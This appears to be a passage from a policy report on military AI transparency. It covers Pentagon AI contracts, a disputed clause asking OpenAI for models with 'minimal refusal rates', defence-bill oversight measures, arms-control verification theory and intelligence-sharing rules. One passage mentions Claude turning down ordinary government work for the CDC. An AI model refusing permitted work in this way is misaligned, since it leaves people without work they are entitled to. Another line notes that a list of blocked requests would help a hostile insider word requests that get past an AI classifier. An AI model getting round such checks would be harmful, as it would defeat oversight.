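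The papers on OpenAI are the most revealing because they include its agreement for classified networks. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Previously, outsiders relied mainly on OpenAI's own statements for this. Under the clause, the engineers help government staff install and use the system, which is different from watching for misuse. A section headed "System Oversight" might explain who watches for misuse, but the government blacked out all of it.

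The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section. Those companies may still have oversight terms in their classified-network agreements, which The Intercept had not yet received. The government also redacted descriptions of products and services it had added to the contracts over time, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The lawsuit established the outline of the relationship and some of its terms, but not how the military has used the models in operations. The public still depends on leaks for that information. In March, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban.

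### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One document in the release led to a dispute over whether it was a contract. It is labelled P00003, the number of an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, and lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. It defines these as models that are for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

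The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that when its reporters checked, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer while the Pentagon looked into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation of the mix-up and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

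OpenAI's spokesperson was firmer, saying the company had never agreed to such language. According to the spokesperson, the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before anyone signed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The two sides and The Intercept differ only over whether OpenAI signed up to this on 6 February. The Pentagon's statement doesn't settle this, because a version that a later amendment replaced would no longer be "active". OpenAI's denial covers past versions, but the company did not provide the signed text that would prove it. The 27 February agreement has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it. It is quite plausible that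 the officials who handled the request made an honest mistake, given how many drafts a contract like this goes through. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, as it discloses in both articles.

Even the signed text might not reveal how the models behave. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that stops turning down ordinary government work, as Claude did with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what requests the Pentagon had in mind, and the papers don't describe any.

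### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 to put much more of this information on record. Its draft of the annual defence bill drew mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority agreed to include. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but sets conditions on how the Pentagon builds and operates the weapons.

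One condition is that systems keep records of "target selection data and logic". If Maven had kept such a record of the strike that killed al-Rawi in Iraq, investigators could at least have established whether the system flagged the car. The logic will be harder to record, because engineers often cannot faithfully explain a neural network's output.

The committee would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop it by revising a policy. The independent testing office would have to check that the systems work, although the same year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting, which Gillibrand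 had also wanted to prohibit.

Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement for an advocacy group, welcomed the draft, citing its reviews of AI models and privacy assessments. But Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued that the Senate's proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A critic of similar wording in a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin told Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole likely to make the law meaningless. That seems too harsh for the committee's draft, which adds concrete requirements such as a way for operators to stop the system. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not address the directive's existing waivers,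 so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the review in an emergency.

The House took a lighter approach to weapons policy. Its bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules, including procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The bill also had its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A law firm's note, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, explains that troops, civilian staff and contractors could make protected reports, with procedures to safeguard classified and proprietary information. A contractor who reports in good faith could not be penalised "on the basis of that report alone", but the Pentagon could still impose penalties on another basis.

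Negotiators then had to merge the two versions. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiators' text on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it before it became law. The next day Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, described it as a draft with several measures to rein in Hegseth.

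Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported that negotiators had removed provisions for more intelligence sharing with Israel that had appeared in the summer versions of the bill. The negotiators kept some measures on testing. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the availability of the independent testing office's annual reports. Another covers a repository for test and evaluation, which may be a response to GAO's suggestion about test data.

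No section title in that part of the compromise mentions target-selection records, AI incidents or the review of autonomous weapons. Negotiators may still have kept measures on these subjects, because Congress can put them elsewhere in a defence bill. For example, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, a subcommittee draft, placed incident reporting under cyberspace. It was therefore unconfirmed on 9 December whether the Senate's three requirements and the Banks–Gillibrand reporting duties had survived, and they are best treated as proposals.

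### How reporting to Congress works in practice

A legal duty to inform Congress does not guarantee a steady supply of information. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), published by Reuters in November 2026, reported that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the federal government had slowed and at times paused during President Trump's second term. It cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Two of them said that legislators and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, in the days after the US intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Maduro in January 2026.

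Officials inside the government lost information too. The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group in Gabbard's office that combines the views of the intelligence agencies, so decision-makers received fewer combined reports on subjects including Iran. Relations improved after Gabbard resigned in June 2026, but two officials said some problems had persisted.

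The Reuters report is about intelligence in general, and two anonymous sources are weak evidence that reports to Congress stopped. If they are right, both interruptions came just after major military operations, when legislators most needed to know what had happened. One of them, the Maduro operation, also raised questions about how the military was using Claude. A committee that was not receiving even routine intelligence reports would have had trouble asking about the software behind them.

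Written reports to Congress have a different problem: there are so many of them. Laws required the Pentagon to produce about 500 in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to a GAO count that Rogelberg cites. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that he could load the relevant papers into an AI tool and get a draft that takes five hours of work instead of 200. If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 140 people full time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was their best in five years. He did not identify the report.

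Faster drafting could help Congress if reports arrive on time and staff spend the saved time checking them. It could also make the reports less informative. Someone who works on a report for 200 hours may notice that two test results contradict each other, or call a colleague who knows why a programme is late. A model working from the files would miss whatever nobody wrote down and might obscure the contradiction. Committee staff would struggle to catch such errors because they often lack the underlying documents. Rogelberg cautions that it is still unclear whether the Pentagon's AI-assisted work is any good.

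### Secrecy and oversight

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an enemy could use. A list of the requests that OpenAI's classifiers block would help a hostile insider word a request that gets past them, so the government may have had a sound reason to withhold at least part of the "System Oversight" section. Suppliers also need some protection, because a company that expects competitors to obtain its test methods through a records request will probably tell the Pentagon less. In principle, a democracy can still control a weapon it keeps secret, because elected representatives can examine the secrets on the voters' behalf.

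That last argument only works if representatives get the information. The Pentagon may tell only a few of them about a special access programme, and the others may not know which AI systems to ask about. Deeks's warning about sloppiness applies here, since officials who expect no informed questions have less reason to keep good records. In October 2026, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for strong limits in the defence bill to hold the Pentagon to its legal and ethical obligations. Michael Klare, a writer on arms control, was less hopeful about legislation. He told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

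Much of what legislators and the public need to know would be of little use to an enemy. They need to know whether a system passed independent tests, how often it has failed, who approved an exception, and whether investigators of a deadly strike examined the software. The notice for autonomous weapons waivers is a good model, because the decision and the reasons are unclassified and only the technical secrets go in the annex. Congress could ask for incident reports in the same form, and for an inventory that names the office software but gives only totals for weapons. Even totals carry some risk, because an enemy would learn from a sudden rise in failures of one type of drone that its jamming was working. The Pentagon would therefore have to publish some figures late or combine them with others.

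## Disclosure between rival states

Armed forces keep many facts from their own legislators and citizens because rivals would read them too. But rivals can also gain from sharing some information with each other. If each side can show that it is respecting a limit on a weapon, both can spend less on preparing to face that weapon. If each can quickly explain an accident, the other is less likely to treat it as an attack. The difficulty is finding information that reassures a rival without helping it fight.

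### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why rival states seldom agree to stop an arms race, even though stopping at the same relative strength would save both money and leave them as safe as before. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

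States often refuse inspections because inspectors see too much. Someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, while revealing so little else that the other state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe, and then no agreement is possible.

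In one mathematical model, rivals could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed only whether they were complying. This holds no matter how tempting cheating is, because inspectors could watch closely enough to catch any violation. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why agreements are rare.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman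 conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That is hard to prove, since governments can go to war for several reasons at once, but the recordings are good evidence that the regime feared inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists could keep count without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked what a factory was making, and Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low.

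The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles shows one way rival states can verify a ban while protecting military secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence.

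Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so their theory may fit other rivalries less well. But the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, identified two properties that help explain why states manage to control some dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how deeply a state's armed forces and economy rely on the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more secrets when integration is high.

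Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The pattern broadly fits their expectations.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements faced few obstacles of this kind | Warships: agreements relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

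*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the difference with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory that houses it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to war.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as drones and cyber weapons, and buying it from commercial suppliers makes both problems worse. The same model can summarise insurance claims or intercepted messages. The only difference may be the data it receives and a few lines of instructions. An operator can change these in minutes, and they are not visible in satellite images. Even a version made for the military can run on ordinary servers.

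A commercial model is also highly integrated. The company that supplies an armed force may use the same data centres to serve banks and hospitals, so an inspector could learn about the company's customers, its methods and unrelated military programmes. A targeting system built by a state laboratory and run on isolated computers would be just as hard to recognise from outside, but inspecting it would expose less.

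Some researchers think the most dangerous AI would be easier to control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, would be easy to distinguish from other AI work and not integrated with the economy. This is plausible for a government project with its own data centres, but less so if a company builds superintelligence by improving the products it already sells.

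The answer also depends on what an agreement limits. Training a very large model takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so Daley considers it fairly visible. How an army later uses the model is much harder to see.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how the two properties combine. It is original to this report, uses invented numbers, and is much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's.

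Let m be the amount of monitoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (inspectors may go anywhere at any time). The chance of catching a cheat is d × m, where d is distinguishability, also from 0 to 1. A cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses P if caught. On average, cheating therefore brings (1 − dm)G − dmP. It stops being worthwhile when this falls to zero, which happens when

m ≥ G / (d(G + P))

The monitored state gains B from the agreement. Exposing all its related secrets would cost it L, but monitoring exposes only a share of them, i × m, where i is integration. The state will tolerate monitoring as long as the loss is no greater than the benefit:

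m ≤ B / (iL)

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring between 0 and 1 meets both conditions. Suppose G = 2, P = 6, B = 3 and L = 10.

| | Missile silos | Commercial AI | Commercial AI, with inspections that expose less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability, d | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Integration, i | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Least monitoring that deters cheating | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
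| Most monitoring the state tolerates | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Is an agreement possible? | Yes | No | Yes |

For silos, the second formula gives 1.5, so the state would tolerate even full monitoring. For commercial AI, inspectors need more than twice the access that the state will allow. In the last column, the economy relies on AI as much as before, but inspectors use methods that reveal less about everything else, which has the same effect as lowering i. Any level of monitoring from 0.83 to 1 would then work.

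An agreement would also be possible with i still at 0.8 if d rose from 0.3 to 0.67, the penalty from 6 to about 16, or the benefit from 3 to about 6.7. With the original penalty and benefit, an agreement requires i to be at most 1.2 times d, and d to be at least 0.25. If the less revealing inspections hide so much that d falls below 0.25, even full monitoring will not deter cheating.

### What the example leaves out

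The example treats monitoring as one-way, although each rival would want to watch the other, and the more secretive one may have more to lose. It also ignores satellites and spies, which can sometimes provide all the monitoring needed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s without inspections because satellites could by then verify compliance. The example also assumes that there are no false alarms and that a state that is caught is always penalized.

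The upper limit on monitoring is simpler in the example than in Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the monitored state only compares its losses with its benefits. In their theory, the danger is that the other state will learn enough to prefer attacking or arming over keeping the agreement. A state might therefore refuse an inspection even when the losses seem small, because of what its rival could do with the results.

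It also matters when a country discovers a violation. Suppose two countries agree to declare large training runs in advance, and one secretly trains a model. Daley says the other has received "information, not a warning" if it finds out only after someone has copied the finished model.

Distinguishability and integration can also change together. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), technology that makes it easier to check an agreement can also make espionage more effective. For example, software that detects a hidden training run from electricity use might also reveal how quickly a rival's best laboratory is working. If d and i rise in the same proportion, an agreement becomes no more likely. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying shares less data, so its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

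Finally, no formula can settle how certain governments must be that a rival is complying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Governments also have to want an agreement, and according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, rivals do not currently seem open to one.

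### Inspecting AI without exposing it

Monitoring computing power is the best candidate for a less revealing method. Data centres could keep records of how they use their chips, and special hardware could use cryptography to confirm a fact, such as the size of a training run, without disclosing the training process. Daley wants any such system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks, but not in a full system facing a hostile intelligence service. Even a series of brief confirmations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

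Monitoring computing power would also miss much of what matters about military AI. A record of chip use may show that a company trained a large model, but not that an army uses the model to choose targets. As training becomes more efficient, a state could also build a more capable model while staying under the same limit on computing power.

Inspectors would have even more trouble checking how a model behaves. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the banned missile from the permitted one by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a result that trained experts can check against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent test. Methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are not yet good enough to produce evidence that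 experts everywhere would accept.

### The Political Declaration

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are a more realistic start. These are voluntary or agreed steps, such as exchanging information, that lower the risk of misreading another state. They don't limit weapons, so they can help even when nobody can prove that a state is complying. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, regulating behaviour that other states can observe may work better than limiting what states own.

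The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023 lists ten measures, including legal reviews, training, rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. States that endorse it promise to make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. Each state decides what is appropriate. The declaration does not set up inspections or a body to receive or compare this information, so other governments can check only what a state chooses to publish.

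One measure calls for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses". This standard suits truck-recognition software better than it suits a general-purpose chatbot, which soldiers can use for tasks nobody listed in advance. A military could still meet the standard by approving and testing each use separately, but an outsider could not tell whether it had.

The work since then has mostly been discussion. UN Web TV's description of a UN side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists exchanges between experts, sharing of good practice, and help for states with less expertise. These activities may improve how the participants test and use AI, but they do less to reassure a government that suspects another of hiding something.

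### The A Coruña summit

The Netherlands and South Korea started a second effort in 2023, a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), a non-binding document that is more specific about confidence-building. It suggests that states share their policies and their methods for legal review and risk assessment, hold joint exercises, consider visits to each other's facilities, and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. The visits and much of the information sharing have to be "consistent with national security".

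Support was weaker than at the earlier summits. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports 40 by late February, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document and more than 50 for the 2023 one. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine.

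The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel did not endorse the document. Its endorsers rarely include both sides of a rivalry. Ukraine, Pakistan, South Korea and Armenia endorsed it, but their respective rivals Russia, India, North Korea and Azerbaijan did not. Greece and Turkey both did, but they are also NATO allies. Most of the governments that agreed to reassure each other were therefore not the ones most likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks.

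The two largest military powers had been more willing to endorse earlier documents. RSIS reports that the United States and China both endorsed the 2023 document and that, of the two, only the United States endorsed the next one, although Dawn describes China as absent both times. RSIS attributes the loss of momentum to a delay to the summit, worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and tension between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland.

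A commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* offers reasons more specific to AI. The commentator suggests that the United States wanted to avoid constraints on transparency, while China disliked vague principles and feared that the rules would lock in the advantages of early movers. This is one person's interpretation, and each government may have had several reasons.

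*Pathways to Action* also leaves out a permanent forum for dialogue, which could have helped rivals in particular. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended one, but RSIS thinks states were wary of the cost of sustaining new institutions. The UN General Assembly had separately called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, planned for June 2026. A UN meeting has the advantage that governments can attend without first endorsing a document.

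### The Vienna Document as a model

Europe already has a detailed system for military transparency between rivals. The Vienna Document applies to all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), members agree to exchange information every year, announce exercises in advance and accept inspections. The OSCE also has a secure communications network that governments can use to clarify their intentions.

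*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes that states inside and outside Europe apply several of the Vienna Document's measures to military AI, which the document does not cover. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, expects rivals to refuse to reveal flaws in their software and doubts that anyone could reliably verify the software. The proposals therefore concentrate on equipment, plans and incidents.

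| Existing measure | Version for AI | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of defence plans and budgets | Spending on military AI, planned purchases and new doctrines | Whether later purchases and exercises match the plans |
| Contact after a dangerous military incident | A quick explanation when an AI-enabled system malfunctions | Whether the explanation fits what its own sensors recorded |
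| Secure communications network | A shared record of incidents, with the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong | Only the incidents it saw for itself |
| Demonstration of new weapons | A display of, for example, an armoured vehicle that plans its own route | What the vehicle does that day, but not its software |

Miotto gives the example of a state that sends an AI-guided surveillance drone to patrol its border. Its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change of policy. The state can answer those questions without revealing any code. If the drone's navigation fails and it strays across the border, a message through an established contact could prevent a confrontation.

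This approach suits the weapons covered by the Vienna Document better than it suits commercial AI. A state can easily display a tank, but a language model that helps officers choose targets has no distinctive equipment to show. Disclosing defence budgets may not help much either, since a state could buy the same model under an office software contract. Disclosing doctrine is more promising because, whatever software a state buys, it can explain which decisions it leaves to people.

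So far, states have only talked about applying these measures to AI. OSCE members held formal discussions about military AI from 2019 to 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document. Miotto thinks an update is unlikely soon because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed so much trust. Cyber security, which is also hard to inspect, provides a useful precedent. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary measures, including exchanging information about their doctrines and reporting vulnerabilities. They adopted some of them after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which suggests that rivals can still agree on modest exchanges when relations are poor.

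### UNIDIR's regional consultations

The UN institute UNIDIR has brought together a wider range of governments. In 2025 it held consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York to prepare for the A Coruña summit. Afina (2026), who attended all five, summarises the results in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Governments shared their national strategies and good practices, and worked through a fictional scenario that ran from buying an AI system to reviewing an incident.

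There were no inspections, and a government could describe its practices as favourably as it liked. But the exercise gave officials a chance to learn how others might react to an AI failure before a real one happened. Many also reported progress since a first round in 2024, such as new national strategies and better procedures for buying AI and reviewing its legality.

The participants repeatedly raised the gap between countries that have technical experts, data and computing power and those that don't. A government with no specialists cannot judge whether a rival's explanation of a malfunction is plausible, so extra information may not reassure it. Afina reports that participants wanted structured, neutral and independent channels for dealing with both states and companies. They also saw companies as decisive, because a supplier's choices about design, data, testing and maintenance shape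 how a military system behaves.

### What companies would have to contribute

Companies already take part in some of these talks. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a private meeting with industry before launching a framework for responsible procurement (UNIDIR, 2026). Collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation joined them. The participants agreed not to attribute remarks, which probably made the conversation franker but leaves outsiders little to check. *Pathways to Action* encourages more contact with industry but does not specify any information that companies should provide.

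Some confidence-building measures would need much more from them.

| Measure | What rivals would exchange | Who could check it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | A model's abilities, limits and test results | Anyone with access to the model could repeat some tests | Companies publish cards for commercial models |
| Incident sharing | What failed, which version was running and what caused it | The other state, if it observed the incident, but the developer or the military would hold most of the evidence | Proposals for sharing between states |
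| Joint testing | Test methods and results | Scientists from both sides could repeat the tests | Proposals for AI, and a precedent in monitoring nuclear tests |

Rivals can already read system cards for commercial models, which give them a rough idea of what a military buyer starts with. Cards for the military versions would be more useful, but also more dangerous to release. Miotto thinks states with advanced systems are unlikely to admit those systems' limits and biases to an adversary deploying similar technology.

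Sharing information about an incident requires less disclosure, because it concerns one failure that the other side may already have noticed. A government can say at once that a drone was off course by mistake. Explaining why may take longer, especially on a classified system, where the drone's maker might not have access to the records. Governments would therefore need to arrange in advance for engineers with security clearance to investigate, and decide how much of the findings to share.

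In joint testing, scientists from rival countries would work out what they can measure. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley proposes something similar for monitoring AI, with laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists testing what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Two decades would be far too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. The scientists could use a model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal a military one.

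### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that disclosure helps an enemy. As with disclosure to the public, this is a good reason to keep detailed test results secret. It is a weaker reason to keep secret who can authorise an attack, or that a drone over a neighbour's territory has malfunctioned. The neighbour already knows where the drone is, and a prompt explanation could stop the neighbour from retaliating.

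Even small disclosures can add up, because a rival that stores every incident report could later use better software to find a pattern in them. States could reduce this risk by sharing an incident's cause only when needed to prevent a misunderstanding, and by leaving technical details out of any permanent record. They would learn less than they could from a fuller record, but that is a reasonable trade-off between rivals.

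Critics can also say that a state can endorse a list of principles, change nothing and enjoy the good publicity. The refusals at A Coruña suggest that signing had some drawback, since otherwise more governments would presumably have signed. But the quarrel between the United States and Europe could also explain some of the refusals, so this isn't strong evidence.

Some promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. They can't tell whether a state trains its operators "sufficiently", but if it announces that it will fly ten autonomous drones in a certain area next Tuesday, its neighbours can see whether it does. Each accurate announcement makes the next one a little more believable, and a false one gives other states a reason to be cautious. Even so, a government could build up a good record and then break it when the stakes are highest, so a rival would be unwise to reduce its defences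 based on announcements alone.

The same problem affects explanations after an incident. A government can easily blame a deliberate intrusion on a software error, and the claim is hard to disprove when the model is opaque. It can make its explanation more credible by offering it before the other side complains, recalling the drone, and grounding others of the same type. These steps have drawbacks for the government, so it is less likely to take them if the drone did what it was supposed to do.

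The remaining objection is that companies have no authority to speak for states or make military commitments. Like Anthropic, they may also be unable to see how an armed force uses their products. A company might exaggerate a rival's progress to win government money, or play down a fault to protect sales. A government could reasonably forbid a supplier to discuss a military system's weaknesses with engineers from a hostile country.

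But companies can be useful without speaking for states. In the arrangement Daley describes, governments would make the commitments, and national laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to produce records showing whether their government is keeping those commitments. The chemical industry played a comparable role in the 1990s, when governments negotiated the treaty banning chemical weapons and manufacturers pressed for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets. AI companies could similarly supply technical facts, while officials would remain responsible for explaining what the armed forces had done with the technology and why.

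## The rules and incentives of intelligence sharing

Allies want each other to know more, but anything one government shares can reach an enemy through a spy, a leak or a careless official. This is a milder version of the problem that rivals face, and allies mostly manage it with rules about who may see a piece of intelligence and what they may do with it.

### One report, from collection to feedback

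Suppose an American agency has recruited an engineer at a missile factory in a hostile country. The engineer reports that 40 missiles will leave by train on 20 May for a port near an ally's shipping lanes. The engineer heard this at a meeting of only six people.

An American intelligence agency writes a report and marks it "secret", which sets the clearance a reader must have. Under the need-to-know rule, a reader must also need the report for their work, so a cleared analyst who studies African elections should not open a report on an unrelated subject. The agency adds two more markings. ORCON, short for originator control, lets the agency keep what ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, calls "knowledge, supervision, and control" of the report's distribution. NOFORN bars release to foreign nationals and governments, including close allies. Instead of NOFORN, the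 agency could have used REL TO, which lists the countries allowed to receive a report.

An American official who works with the ally thinks its navy should have the warning, and asks the agency to release it. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive from 2013, sets out how the agency should decide. Its disclosure officer considers whether sharing would benefit the United States, and whether the ally is likely to protect the report and not use it against American interests. If the ally is unlikely to protect the report adequately, the agency can still share it in exceptional cases, provided the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. The agency should normally answer within seven working days and explain any refusal in writing. After a refusal, the official can suggest different wording. The director of national intelligence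 settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

The usual compromise is a tearline, a version of a report that keeps the substance but omits whatever would identify the source. A directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012) tells agencies to write tearlines "for the broadest possible readership". In this case, the tearline might read: "About 40 missiles will probably leave the factory in the second half of May." If the hostile government obtained the original report, it would have six suspects, but it could not tell from the tearline whether the information came from a person, a phone call or a satellite. However, the ally no longer has the exact date and cannot judge how good the source is.

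The agency can show the tearline to an allied official or hand over a copy to keep. Either way, under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, it should be confident that the ally will not pass the intelligence on, or use it for anything other than the stated purpose, without the agency's approval. Under this form of originator control between governments, an ally that received the warning to protect its ships would have to ask before giving it to a neighbour, citing it in court or using it to train an AI model. If the ally wanted the intelligence in order to bomb the train, the request would have to go to the US National Security Council. The Americans would likewise need British consent to share any part of the report that came from Britain.

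The ally sends a patrol, counts 36 missiles arriving at the port, and tells the Americans. The count helps the agency judge how reliable the engineer is, and it also gives the agency something in return for what it shared. Under ODNI's criteria, receiving information of comparable value from the recipient is one of the benefits that can justify a release.

### From the wartime agreements to the Five Eyes

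Britain and the United States began sharing decoded messages before the United States entered the Second World War. In February 1941, American codebreakers visiting Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, brought a replica of the machine they used to read Japan's diplomatic messages. *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage* (von Stein and Miner, 2023) describes how the 1943 BRUSA agreement formalised this cooperation. Each side agreed to share everything it learned about intercepting and decoding Axis military signals, and to follow common security rules. The Americans concentrated on Japanese military traffic and the British on German and Italian traffic.

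The United States had usually cut back its intelligence services after a war, but after the Second World War President Truman authorised continued cooperation in a one-sentence memorandum. The UKUSA agreement followed in 1946. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined formally, forming the Five Eyes.

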